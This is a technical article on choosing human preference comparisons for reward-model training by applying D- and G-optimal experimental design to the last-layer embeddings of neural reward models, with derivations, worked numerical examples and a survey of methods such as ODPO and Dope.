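# Choosing preference queries with optimal design on the last-layer embeddings of neural reward models

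## Reward models, comparisons and how much a comparison tells us

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way of fitting a language model to people's preferences. Raters read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each response a numerical score, and then train the language model to write responses that score highly. Optimal design, an older branch of statistics, deals with choosing which measurements to take when each one costs money. In RLHF, it can be used to choose which pairs of responses to send to the raters.

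Most work that combines optimal design with neural reward models takes the vector of numbers that a reward model computes just before its final score, treats that vector as a fixed description of the response, and applies the design theory of linear models to it. This method takes little compute and rests on decades of theory. Treating the vector as fixed is a simplification, because the network that produces it usually changes when developers retrain it on the raters' answers.

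### Backbone, head and score

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model, which turns a text into a long vector and then turns that vector into probabilities for the next word. They replace the last step with a small component, called the head, that outputs a single number. The layers they keep are called the backbone. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind paper, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) replace the output layer of a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model with a head that has random starting weights.

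Whatever the head contains, its final step is linear: it multiplies each entry of a vector by a weight and adds up the products. Write x for the prompt, y for the response, φ(x, y) for the vector that enters this final step and θ for the weights. The score is then

r(x, y) = φ(x, y)·θ.

The vector φ(x, y) is the last-layer embedding, also called the features. It is the backbone's output if the head consists only of the linear step, or the output of the head's earlier layers if it has any. Usage varies, and Asghari and colleagues reserve "last-layer embedding" for the backbone's output.

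*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives embedding lengths of 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 8,192 for LLaMA 70B. A linear head on a 4,096-entry embedding has 4,096 unknown weights, and the raters' answers have to determine all of them.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Raters give choices and the reward model gives scores, so training needs a rule that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between the two scores. Let z = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂) be the feature difference of the pair. The probability that a rater prefers response 1 is

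p = σ(z·θ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

σ is the sigmoid, so a score gap of 0 gives response 1 a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Fitting θ to a set of answers is then ordinary logistic regression with z as the covariate.

Bradley and Terry's original 1952 model estimated a separate score for each item, such as a chess player, from the results of comparisons. A reward model must score responses that no rater has seen, so it estimates scores by regression on features instead. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) traces this regression version to Springall in 1973.

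Under the Bradley–Terry model, adding the same constant to every score changes no probability. Comparisons therefore reveal only differences between scores, and the final layer needs no intercept. The model also assumes that all raters would score responses the same way. Liu and colleagues warn that raters differ in expertise, attention and values, and that ignoring this can bias the estimated reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends reading Bradley–Terry as "a local approximation to a complex feedback process", which seems about right. The design theory below treats the model as exact.

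### What a label costs

Human comparisons are slow and fairly expensive. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one human-labelled pair costs about $1.30, or $13,000 for 10,000 pairs. The estimate divides the crowdworker bill of an earlier data collection, at least $60,000, by its number of samples, and covers only labour. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large annotation effort for reward models, gives a lower range of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. It reports that each pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes, and that a team of fewer than 20 trained annotators finished 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week. At that rate, 10,000 pairs would take about a month.

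Training takes relatively little computation, at least when only a small part of the network is updated. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) retrained a three-layer head on 10,000 labelled pairs in a few minutes on a GPU server. Candidate pairs are also easy to produce, since a language model can generate as many responses as needed.

A language model can also do the labelling. Banerjee and colleagues put the cost of a synthetic pair, including generation, at one to two cents. At every matched budget up to $1,000, the models they trained on synthetic helpfulness data did at least as well as those trained on human data. But the gains from synthetic data levelled off after a few hundred dollars, while the gains from human data kept growing, and at $13,000 human data gave better results for two of the three model families. On summarization, human data never caught up. They trained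 language models directly on the preferences, without a separate reward model, so the comparison applies only loosely to reward models. It does suggest that careful selection is worth the trouble when a developer specifically wants human or expert judgement and cannot afford much of it.

Some evidence suggests that selecting which pairs to label can reduce the number of labels needed. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports results comparable to or better than those of static datasets with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data. Asghari and colleagues used fewer than 20,000 choices to match a conventional pipeline trained on 200,000, but the choices came from a Gemini-based reward model instead of human raters, and their method changes much besides how pairs are selected.

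### The information in one comparison

To choose pairs well, we need to measure how much we will learn about θ from an answer. The standard measure in statistics is Fisher information, which we can derive by differentiating the log-likelihood twice.

Let c equal 1 if the rater picks response 1 and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of θ given this answer is

ℓ(θ) = c log p + (1 − c) log(1 − p), with p = σ(z·θ).

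The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p). Using this, the first derivative of ℓ with respect to θ simplifies to (c − p)z, which is the surprise in the answer times the feature difference. Differentiating again gives −p(1 − p)zzᵀ, where zzᵀ is the d × d matrix formed by multiplying every entry of z by every other, and d is the length of the embedding. The answer c has dropped out. The curvature of the log-likelihood is the same whichever response the rater picks, so one can compute it before asking anybody. Summing over the labelled pairs and reversing the sign gives the information matrix:

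H = Σ p(1 − p) zzᵀ.

Large entries in H mean that the likelihood is sharply curved and constrains θ tightly. With many labels, the estimate of θ is approximately normal around the true value, with covariance H⁻¹. This holds if the Bradley–Terry model is right, the score is linear in the features, and the features stay fixed.

The p in this formula depends on θ, which is still being learned, so in practice one uses the probability that the current reward model predicts. H also has no inverse when there are fewer labelled pairs than dimensions. With 1,000 pairs and 4,096 dimensions, for example, its rank is at most 1,000. The usual remedy is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix, λI, to H, which amounts to assuming a normal prior on the weights with mean zero and variance 1/λ.

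Each pair contributes information equal to p(1 − p)zzᵀ. The matrix zzᵀ depends on the distance and direction between the two responses in embedding space. If p stays the same, doubling the distance quadruples the information. When two responses are nearly identical, z is close to zero, and a rater's choice between them provides almost no information about θ.

The quantity p(1 − p) measures how uncertain the answer is. It peaks at 0.25 when p is 50% and falls to 0.105 at 88% and 0.018 at 98%. Shen and colleagues compare a lopsided pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, where we learn little about either player from the result.

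Among pairs with the same z, near-ties are the most informative, but this does not hold in general. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) builds its method on the intuition that near-ties are informative because they are the most ambiguous pairs. A longer z makes a comparison more informative, but lengthening z in the direction of θ also widens the score gap and pushes p towards certainty, which makes the comparison less informative. Suppose all candidates lie along θ and differ only in length. The information in a pair with score gap t is then proportional to t²p(1 − p), which is zero for a tie and reaches its maximum at a gap of about 2.4, where the reward model predicts a 92% to 8% split.

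A rough calculation suggests how much room uncertainty alone leaves. Banerjee and colleagues cite a 63% rate of agreement between raters on Anthropic's helpfulness data. If two raters answer independently with the same p, they agree with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p), so 63% agreement implies an average p(1 − p) of 0.185. The ceiling is 0.25. On data like these, picking only perfect ties could raise this factor by about a third, and any larger gain would have to come from choosing better feature differences. (Raters with different tastes also disagree, so the true average may well be lower.)

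### D-optimal and G-optimal designs

A design allocates the labelling budget over the pool of candidate pairs. Each design produces its own matrix H. Matrices have no natural order from small to large, so to compare designs we have to choose a number that summarizes each H.

The D-optimal design maximises the determinant of H. The plausible values of θ fill an ellipsoid around the estimate with volume proportional to 1/√det H, so this design makes the ellipsoid as small as possible. Multiplying every embedding by the same invertible matrix changes the determinant of every design by the same factor, so the ranking of designs stays the same. This holds exactly only without the λI term and if the predictions p do not change.

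For a pair with feature difference z, the variance of the predicted score gap is zᵀH⁻¹z. The G-optimal design minimises the largest such variance over the pool. Other criteria include A-optimality, which minimises the sum of the variances of the weights. Shen and colleagues prefer D-optimality because it requires neither inverting H nor specifying in advance which pairs the model will need to predict.

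*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) relies on the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, which links the D- and G-criteria. In the theorem, a design is a set of proportions π(z) that sum to one. Let V = Σ π(z) zzᵀ, which is the information matrix without the factor p(1 − p). The same proportions maximise det V (the D-criterion) and minimise the largest value of zᵀV⁻¹z (the G-criterion), and that minimum equals d, the number of dimensions. With n labels allocated in these proportions, the largest value is therefore d/n, however large the pool.

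With p(1 − p) restored, the theorem applies to the rescaled vectors √(p(1 − p))·z. The D-optimal design therefore minimises the largest variance weighted by p(1 − p), and may not minimise the largest unweighted variance. Scheid and colleagues assume that all embeddings and θ have length at most 1, so no score gap exceeds 2 and p(1 − p) lies between 0.105 and 0.25. The worst-case variance of the D-optimal design is then within a factor of about 2.4 of the best achievable.

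Since p(1 − p) never exceeds 0.25, the theorem also implies that no design can bring the largest variance below 4d/n. With a 4,096-entry embedding and 10,000 labels, this bound is 1.64, or a standard deviation of about 1.3 on the score gap. An error of that size is enough to move a prediction from 50% to 78%. The bound assumes that the pool's feature differences spread over all 4,096 directions and that there is no λI term. If the differences vary mainly in a few hundred directions, the largest variance can be much smaller.

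### Choosing pairs one at a time

Finding the best set of 500 pairs among 20,000 candidates is a combinatorial problem that nobody solves exactly. The simplest workable substitute is greedy: add the single pair that raises log det H the most, update H, and repeat. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of lecture slides, gives the gain in closed form:

log det(H + p(1 − p)zzᵀ) − log det H = log(1 + p(1 − p) · zᵀH⁻¹z).

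So the gain is large for pairs whose answer is uncertain and whose score gap is still poorly estimated. The second condition makes the rule avoid redundant pairs, because labelling one pair also reduces the variance of the estimated score gap for every other pair whose embedding difference points in a similar direction.

After choosing a pair one does not need to invert H afresh. The inverse changes by a matrix built from a single vector, a so-called rank-one update:

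H⁻¹ becomes H⁻¹ − p(1 − p)(H⁻¹z)(H⁻¹z)ᵀ / (1 + p(1 − p) · zᵀH⁻¹z).

Updating the inverse this way takes on the order of d² operations, compared with d³ for a fresh inversion. Greedy selection does not always find the best set, but it achieves at least 63% of the largest possible total gain as long as the predictions p stay fixed during selection. This follows from a classical theorem, which applies because the gain from a given pair never increases as other pairs are added.

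To illustrate the rule, suppose the embedding has two entries, the current estimate is θ = (0.5, 0), and the pool holds five pairs. No labels exist yet and λ = 1, so H starts as the identity matrix.

| Pair | z | p | p(1 − p) | Gain at the start | Gain after labelling A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 4) | 0.50 | 0.250 | 1.61 | – |
| B | (1, 3) | 0.62 | 0.235 | 1.21 | 0.51 |
| C | (4, 0) | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
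| D | (12, 0) | 0.998 | 0.0025 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| E | (0, 0.4) | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Pair A has the largest gain, log(1 + 0.25 × 16) = log 5, and is chosen first. The update lowers the second diagonal entry of H⁻¹ from 1 to 0.2 and leaves the first at 1. Pair B had the second-largest gain at the start, but it points in nearly the same direction as A, so its gain drops by more than half. Pair C's gain doesn't change and is now the largest, so C is chosen second.

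Labelling A and C gives a det H of 13.4. Labelling A and B, the comparisons with the two largest initial gains, would have given 8.3. The result would have been 6.8 for A and D, which have the two longest differences, and 5.0 for A and E, the two exact ties.

Pair D has by far the largest prediction variance in the pool, 144 at the start, so a G-optimal design would focus on reducing it. Asking a rater about D lowers that variance to 106, while asking about C lowers it to 54. C is the better question even for learning about D, because it lies in the same direction and its answer is less predictable. The linear model allows this inference from C to D, but the inference is an extrapolation and holds only if the score grows linearly from (4, 0) to (12, 0).

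The ranking also depends on the current estimate of θ. If θ were (0.1, 0) instead, the predicted probability for D would be 0.77 and its gain 3.28, twice that of A. A poor early model can therefore produce a poor design, which is one reason to choose pairs in several rounds.

### The loop, and what retraining changes

In practice, selection runs in a loop. In each round, the current reward model computes embeddings and predictions for a pool of unlabelled pairs, a selection rule picks a batch, raters label it, and the developers retrain the reward model on everything labelled so far. Shen and colleagues drew 500 prompts per round with ten responses each, which gives 45 pairs per prompt and 22,500 pairs per round, and they labelled batches of between 125 and 1,000 pairs. Their D-optimal rules worked better with small batches and frequent retraining. The labels came from open reward models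 instead of human raters, as is common in this literature.

The formulas above assume that z stays fixed when developers retrain the reward model. Whether it does depends on which parts of the network they train, and there are three cases.

(a) If the backbone is frozen and the head is linear, only the head's weights θ change during training. The backbone's features stay fixed, so z is exact and only the predictions p need updating. Scheid and colleagues assume this case, with a known feature map in which the reward is linear, so they can choose all the pairs before collecting any labels.

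(b) The backbone is frozen and the head is a small trained network. The features that enter the final linear step come from the head's hidden layers, so they change with every retraining. Shen and colleagues use this setup. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) also use it, placing a small network on top of Gemini Nano's embedding and blocking gradients from reaching the layers below. Recomputing the features after each round takes little compute, because one can store the backbone's output once and rerun only the head.

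(c) Fine-tuning the whole model changes the backbone and the head, and therefore every embedding in the pool. Liu and colleagues describe this end-to-end training as the usual way of implementing reward models for language models, and Asghari and colleagues also update both the backbone and the head after each batch of 64 prompts. Updating the embeddings requires running every candidate response through the full backbone again, which is 5,000 responses a round for a pool like that of Shen and colleagues.

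## Treating only the last layer as unknown

The design formulas require fixed features, which a reward model has only if its backbone is frozen and its head is linear. Developers also apply the formulas to reward models whose lower layers are trained on the same labels. They choose pairs as if the lower layers were already correct, then retrain those layers on the answers.

### The neural-linear approximation

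The score is φ_w(x, y)·θ, where w denotes all the weights below the final linear step. Training estimates both w and θ. The neural-linear approximation treats the estimate of w as the true value and describes the remaining uncertainty as a normal distribution over θ alone. The distribution's mean is the trained θ and its covariance is H⁻¹, where H is the information matrix of the previous section plus λI. Each feature difference z is computed with the network as currently trained. The variance of a predicted score gap, zᵀH⁻¹z, therefore leaves out uncertainty about w.

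The normal distribution here is a Laplace approximation, which fits a normal curve to the peak of the true distribution. It becomes exact if each measurement is a number with normal noise instead of a choice between two responses. Ober and Rasmussen (2019) define the model for that case in *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression*. They call the weights below the last layer hyperparameters, meaning quantities that a fitting procedure sets to a single value, with no error bars.

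The idea is older than language models. Snoek, Rippel and colleagues (2015), in *Scalable Bayesian Optimization Using Deep Neural Networks*, cite work from 2008, 2010 and 2014 that did Bayesian inference over only the last layer. They wanted to tune machine-learning systems with few trial runs. The computation for a Gaussian process, the standard tool, grows with the cube of the number of observations. For Bayesian linear regression on a network's last hidden layer, it grows linearly with the number of observations and with the cube of the number of features, and their network had only about 50 features. They found that the usual rectified linear units, whose output has no upper limit, could produce extremely large uncertainty estimates, so they used bounded units.

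Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018) tested this approach, which they called Neural Linear, in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*. They used contextual bandits, problems in which a learner sees a situation, picks one of several actions and observes only that action's reward. They updated the linear regression after every observation and the network only periodically. Among about fifty algorithm variants, the three Neural Linear versions had mean ranks between 17.4 and 22.4 (lower is better). The same kind of network without an uncertainty estimate ranked between 28.7 and 30.7, and variational inference, which fits an approximate distribution over all the weights, ranked between 34.4 and 39.8.

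The result is less impressive than these ranks suggest, because Bayesian linear regression on the raw inputs, without a network, reached a mean rank of 13.9. Neural Linear helped where the problem required nonlinear features. On the Statlog data, its regret (the reward lost by not always choosing the best action) was about 1% of random choice's, against about 7% for the linear method. On a synthetic problem that rewards exploration, it did almost ten times better than the network without uncertainty estimates.

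Riquelme and colleagues suspect that the gains come from separating feature learning from uncertainty estimation. Methods that learn both together need long training, so a learner that must act before training converges has to use unconverged uncertainty estimates. The last-layer calculation can be solved exactly at every step, although it may be the wrong problem to solve.

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration*, later gave a version of the method with a regret guarantee. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, have since applied the approximation to preference learning. They kept the backbone of a small language model, Pythia-70M, frozen, treated only the reward head's weights (about 512) as unknown, and used the variances to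 choose queries.

### What other methods count as unknown

Gradient features extend the last-layer calculation to every weight in the network. A response's gradient vector contains the derivative of its score with respect to each of the network's P weights. The derivatives with respect to θ are the embedding φ, and the other P − d entries measure how the score changes with the weights in the lower layers. The difference between two responses' gradient vectors then replaces z. For small changes in the weights, the score is approximately linear in these features, so the formulas of optimal design still apply.

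A full Bayesian treatment puts a probability distribution on all the weights and accounts for their nonlinear effects, which requires sampling or a simplified family of distributions. An ensemble trains several copies of the model, or of part of it, from different random starting points and uses their disagreement as the measure of uncertainty. This covers only the parts that each copy trains, so an ensemble of small heads on a shared backbone leaves out uncertainty about the backbone, as the last-layer method does.

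| Approach | What it treats as unknown | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | The d weights of the final step | A d × d matrix |
| Gradient features | All P weights, for small changes around their current values | A P × P matrix, or one gradient per labelled response |
| Full Bayesian treatment | All P weights, including nonlinear effects | Sampling, or fitting a distribution over P weights |
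| Ensemble of K models | Whatever each member trains | K trainings and K predictions per response |

Even for a small head, the last-layer matrix is far smaller than the matrix for the gradient features of the whole head. A head with three hidden layers of 64 units on a 4,096-entry backbone output has a 64 × 64 last-layer matrix, which holds 4,096 numbers. The head has 270,400 weights without intercepts, so the matrix for its gradient features holds 73 billion numbers, about 290 gigabytes in single precision. Xu and colleagues make the same comparison between their method and NeuralUCB, an earlier bandit algorithm that inverts the matrix for the whole network.

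With a standard determinant identity, log det H can be computed without the large matrix, from an n × n matrix of inner products between the gradient differences, where n is the number of labels. For 10,000 labels, storing the differences takes about 11 gigabytes for this head, but would take about 360 terabytes for a nine-billion-weight network. Gradient features are practical for a trained head on a frozen backbone, but not, in this plain form, for a fully fine-tuned model.

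Cercola and colleagues list three obstacles to applying the Laplace approximation to a whole network. Computing the matrix of second derivatives requires a pass over a dataset that keeps growing, the matrix's size grows with the square of the number of weights, and the matrix may be indefinite, meaning that it implies negative variances in some directions. It can be indefinite because the score is no longer linear in the weights, so differentiating the log-likelihood twice gives an extra term, (c − p) times the second derivative of the score gap. This term depends on the rater's answer and can have either sign. Its average over the answers is zero if the model is right, so the information matrix built from gradient features omits it and never implies a negative variance.

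### What the approximation leaves out

Let u be the part of a pair's gradient difference that belongs to the lower weights w, so the whole gradient difference is (z, u). The information matrix for all the weights has four blocks:

- H_θθ = Σ p(1 − p) zzᵀ, which is the last-layer matrix;
- H_ww = Σ p(1 − p) uuᵀ, the information about the lower weights;
- H_θw = Σ p(1 − p) zuᵀ and its transpose H_wθ, which record how far changes in θ and in w have the same effect on the labelled score gaps.

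If w is known, the information about θ is H_θθ. If w must also be estimated, it is the Schur complement

S = H_θθ − H_θw H_ww⁻¹ H_wθ.

The subtracted matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so S never exceeds H_θθ in any direction. The two are equal only if H_θw is zero. Otherwise, some of the information the labels appear to give about θ could equally be an effect of w, and the subtraction removes that part. If there are more lower weights than labels, H_ww has no inverse and needs its own ridge term, but the inequality still holds. Fixing an unknown quantity in a joint normal distribution never increases the variance of the others, so the last-layer variance of a score gap is never larger than the variance with w unknown.

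The determinant of the full matrix splits in a similar way:

log det H = log det H_θθ + log det(H_ww − H_wθ H_θθ⁻¹ H_θw).

A last-layer D-optimal design maximises the first term and leaves out the second, which measures how much information the labels give about w once θ is accounted for.

A model with two weights, w and θ, shows both problems. Let each response be a number x between −1 and 1, with the single feature φ(x) = x + wx². Suppose the current estimates are w = 0 and θ = 1. The model's score is then x, so x = 1 ranks best. The gradient features at these estimates are x for θ and x² for w.

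| Pair | Last-layer difference z | Gradient difference (z, u) | p(1 − p) | Last-layer information p(1 − p)z² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 2 | (2, 0) | 0.105 | 0.42 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | (1, 1) | 0.197 | 0.20 |
| 1 and −0.17 | 1.17 | (1.17, 0.97) | 0.181 | 0.25 |
| 0.17 and −1 | 1.17 | (1.17, −0.97) | 0.181 | 0.25 |

With one unknown weight, the last-layer D-optimal design assigns every query to the most informative pair, 1 against −1. The feature difference for this pair is (1 + w) − (−1 + w) = 2 for any w, so the answers determine θ but give no information about w. Other comparisons do depend on w. For example, the score gap between 1 and 0 is θ(1 + w).

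Suppose the truth is θ = 1 and w = −1.5. Raters then prefer 1 to −1 with probability 88%, exactly as the model predicts, so no number of labels on this pair will show an error. Retraining the whole model doesn't help, because the pair's score gap has zero derivative with respect to w, so w stays at 0. But the true score of 1 is −0.5 and the true score of 0 is 0, so raters prefer 0, while the model gives 1 a 73% chance of winning. After 100 labels, the last-layer formula gives the score gap between 1 and 0 a standard deviation of 0.15, but the error in that gap is 1.5. A language model trained to maximise this reward would settle on x = 1, when the best response is x = 1/3.

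In the last-layer matrix, each label for the pair of 1 and 0 counts as 0.20 units of information about θ. But the answers depend on θ and w only through the product θ(1 + w), so raising θ and lowering w can leave every prediction for that pair unchanged. If all the labels come from this pair, the Schur complement S is zero.

D-optimal design on the gradient features splits the budget equally between the last two pairs in the table, each of which compares one end of the interval with a point slightly past the middle. This gives about 40% less information on θ than comparing 1 with −1, but it also measures w. With 100 labels, the standard deviations at the current estimates are 0.20 for θ, 0.24 for w and 0.31 for the gap between 1 and 0. If w is −1.5, raters will choose 1 over −0.17 about 43% of the time instead of the predicted 76%, and the error will show up within a few dozen labels.

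This example slightly favors gradient features. Every score of the form θ(x + wx²) is a linear combination of x and x², so a linear model in gradient features can represent the true score however far w is from its estimate. In a deep network, the linear approximation holds only near the current weights.

Ober and Rasmussen found a related failure in real networks. They trained small networks, with one or two hidden layers of 50 units, on regression datasets with the middle of the input range removed, then tested them inside the gap. Neural-linear models whose lower layers came from ordinary training failed catastrophically on some of the datasets because their error bars in the gap were far too small. They note that ordinary training does not encourage a network to learn features that would make it uncertain where it has no data. The last-layer designs in the example leave such a gap because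 they label only the two ends of the interval.

### Reasons to expect it to work anyway

Shen and colleagues apply D-optimal design to the last layer of a small trained head and offer two explanations for the method's good results. One is an analogy with empirical Bayes, which fits the parameters of a prior to the data. In this analogy, the lower layers transform a simple normal prior on the last-layer weights into a prior on reward functions, so training the lower layers amounts to choosing that prior. Shen and colleagues suggest this may explain why the last-layer method was more stable than BatchBALD, a fully Bayesian selection rule that also has to express uncertainty about the lower layers.

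Taken literally, empirical Bayes would choose w to maximise the marginal likelihood, which averages over all values of θ. Under the Laplace approximation, its logarithm is

ℓ(θ, w) − (λ/2)|θ|² + (d/2) log λ − ½ log det H,

evaluated at the best-fitting θ. Ordinary training maximises only the first two terms. The last one penalises features that let the data pin down many weights sharply, and leaving it out makes overfitting easier. Snoek and colleagues compared the two procedures, found the results similar, and kept ordinary training because the other requires inverting a d × d matrix at every training step.

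Ober and Rasmussen's results are more mixed. Their best models, which led by a clear margin on the gap datasets, maximised the marginal likelihood and also treated the noise level as uncertain. But a simpler version that maximised the marginal likelihood with a penalty on the weights did worst on those datasets. They warn that the procedure tends to overfit when there are many hyperparameters. The head discussed above has about 270,000 lower weights, which 10,000 binary answers cannot determine. The empirical-Bayes reading therefore gives some reason to hope that w is close to right, but no assurance.

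The other explanation is a conjecture by Shen and colleagues that the embeddings of foundation models are already close to linear features for reward, which would leave the lower layers of the head little to learn. In that case, w would barely affect the Schur complement. The conjecture can be checked, and if true, it would be a good reason to trust the approximation.

*RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compares uncertainty methods for reward models, including a Bayesian linear head, an ensemble of small nonlinear heads, an ensemble of LoRA adapters (small trainable additions to all the layers of a model) and a method that randomly switches off units. It starts either from general-purpose Qwen 3 models or from versions that Skywork had already tuned as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. It evaluates the methods with a score that rewards confident correct predictions and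 penalises confident mistakes.

The Bayesian linear head performed best in most settings. But it and the ensemble of heads, the two methods with a frozen backbone, gained a lot from starting with a reward-tuned model. When they started from general-purpose models, they did worse than the two methods that also fine-tuned the layers below. So the near-linear features seem to come largely from reward training, and a general-purpose foundation model may not have them. The approximation is therefore much better suited to a developer who starts from a strong existing reward model and wants labels for a new domain than to one who starts from scratch.

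The evidence for pair selection is indirect, because *RewardUQ* tests predictions and doesn't select any pairs. It also computes error bars for each response separately and calls a preference confident if the two intervals don't overlap. Optimal design uses the variance of the difference, which can be far smaller when two responses have similar embeddings. *RewardUQ*'s linear head leaves out the factor p(1 − p), so the matrix needs no recalculation when θ changes. Since p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, this makes the stated variances at least four times too small before any rescaling. It also gives pairs with a nearly certain preference as much weight as pairs that could go either way.

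### More dimensions than labels

The approximation reduces the number of unknowns from billions to d, but d can still be larger than the labelling budget. When it is, the determinant of H without the λI term is zero for every design, so the D-criterion can't be used to compare sets of pairs. Adding λI makes the determinant positive, but the choice of pairs then depends heavily on λ.

To see how, split a candidate's feature difference z into a part inside the space spanned by the labelled differences and a part z_out perpendicular to it. Then

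zᵀH⁻¹z = (the same expression for the inside part) + |z_out|²/λ.

The labels reduce only the first term. If 500 labelled differences point in random directions in 4,096 dimensions, a new random difference has on average 88% of its squared length outside their span, so the prior determines nearly all of its variance. Real embeddings are less evenly spread, so the share outside the span is smaller.

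When λ is very small, the part of z outside the span of the labeled differences dominates the score. The greedy rule then picks pairs with long differences in directions that no label has covered, whether or not those directions are related to what people prefer. When λ is very large, H hardly changes as labels are added, and the rule ranks pairs by p(1 − p)|z|² with almost no penalty for redundancy.

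Four of the five pairs in the previous section's example show how much this matters. Pair A, (0, 4), is the first choice at each of the three values of λ below. Once A is labeled, pairs B, C and D have the following gains.

| Pair | z | Gain after A, λ = 0.01 | Gain after A, λ = 1 | Gain after A, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | (1, 3) | 3.22 | 0.51 | 0.022 |
| C | (4, 0) | 5.13 | 0.99 | 0.017 |
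| D | (12, 0) | 3.60 | 0.30 | 0.004 |

At λ = 100, the second choice is B, which largely repeats A. At λ = 0.01, the second choice is C, and even D, whose answer the model predicts with 99.8% confidence, ranks above B.

One way to set λ is to check what it implies before collecting any labels. The prior standard deviation of a score gap is |z|/√λ. For differences of length 4, λ = 1 gives a standard deviation of 4, which implies that many preferences are nearly unanimous. With λ = 100 it is 0.4, and most predictions stay between 40% and 60%. Data on how often raters actually agree can rule out such extremes. Another way is to tune λ on held-out labels, as *RewardUQ* does, discarding poorly calibrated settings first. The held-out labels come from the same budget, however, which is a problem when labels are scarce. Skipping the tuning is also risky. For each of their two-layer models, Ober and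 Rasmussen found at least one dataset on which untuned settings made the predictions significantly worse.

Projection reduces the dimension by replacing the embedding with a shorter vector. Principal components analysis keeps the directions in which the pool's feature differences vary most. These directions may well reflect topic, length or language, while a direction that separates a correct answer from a subtly wrong one can vary little and be dropped. A random projection favours no direction and roughly preserves lengths and angles, but it mixes the relevant directions with the irrelevant ones. Both methods replace the question of which weights matter with a guess about which combinations of weights matter.

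A trained bottleneck layer is a third kind of projection. Shen and colleagues use hidden layers of 64 units in their main experiments, so their information matrix is 64 × 64, and even their smallest batch of 125 pairs can give it full rank. They found that doubling the width to 128 made little difference. The bottleneck also reduces the lower bound of 4d/n on the largest variance of a score gap. With 10,000 labels, the corresponding bound on the standard deviation falls from about 1.3 at 4,096 dimensions to 0.16 at 64.

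Most of that improvement comes from counting fewer weights as unknown. The 262,144 weights that compress the backbone's output into the first 64 units are also learned from the labels, but they are now part of w, whose uncertainty the formula ignores. The smaller figure may be close to the truth if a well-trained reward model supplies these weights, but it is too optimistic if the same few thousand labels have to determine them.

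## Choosing comparisons from last-layer features: the methods and their results

Published methods that choose comparisons from last-layer features differ mainly in how often they update the model. Some compute a single design before collecting any ratings. Others refit the last-layer weights, or a whole head, between batches and use the new predictions to choose the next pairs.

### Designs fixed before any label

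ODPO, a four-step method from Scheid and colleagues, collects raters' preferences in a single round. Its features can come from an off-the-shelf text encoder such as BERT or from a trained language model with its last layer removed.

1. Embed every response in the pool and compute z for every pair of responses to the same prompt.
2. Find the proportions π(z) that approximately minimise the largest value of zᵀV⁻¹z. The Frank–Wolfe algorithm starts from equal proportions and repeatedly moves some weight to the pair whose variance is currently largest.
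3. With a budget of T labels, ask raters about each pair roughly T·π(z) times. One pair may go to several raters, and many pairs go to none.
4. Fit θ to all the answers at once, by logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.

The design leaves out the factor p(1 − p), because no model exists yet that could predict p.

Scheid and colleagues measure success by regret. The fitted model picks the response with the highest estimated score for each prompt, and the regret is the largest resulting shortfall in true reward across prompts. They prove that regret shrinks at the rate d/√T, up to a logarithmic factor, and that no method can improve on d/√T in the worst case.

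The two bounds have the same rate, but the constant is 30 in the upper bound and about 0.0017 in the lower one, a factor of roughly 18,000. Rewards in this setting lie between −1 and 1, so the regret cannot exceed 2. For d = 64, the upper bound on the expected regret falls below 2 only after about 13.5 million labels. The theorem is a good reason to expect steady improvement as the budget grows, but it gives no estimate of how many labels a developer would save, and the paper's main text has no experiments.

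Scheid and colleagues also construct a sequence of prompts on which no algorithm's regret goes to zero if it must pick a pair for each prompt before seeing the next. A developer who wants a guarantee that regret goes to zero has to assemble the pool of prompts before choosing any pairs.

*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea from pairs to lists. In its method, Dope, a rater sees one question with K answers and either scores each answer or ranks them all. The method takes each answer's feature vector as given. When raters rank the answers, each of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs in a list adds a term zzᵀ to the matrix V, so a list of five answers adds ten terms.

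They extend the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem to lists by proving that the proportions that maximise det V also minimise the largest total variance of any list, and that this minimum is again d. The method computes these proportions once and draws n lists at random according to them. There is always an optimal design that uses at most d(d + 1)/2 different lists, however many the pool contains. This limit is 2,080 lists for a 64-entry embedding and 8.4 million for a 4,096-entry one.

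They also give an example in which the D-optimal design is much better than uniform sampling. Each list has two answers, and raters score both. The second answer always has the features (0, 0, 1). The first has (1, 0, 0) in every list but one, where it has (0, 1, 0). Suppose there are 1,000 lists and 1,000 queries. Uniform sampling picks the odd list once on average, so its first answer's score has a variance of about 1, in units of the rating noise. The D-optimal design uses half the queries on the odd list, which cuts that variance to 0.002. The variance for the common first answer rises only from 0.001 to 0.002.

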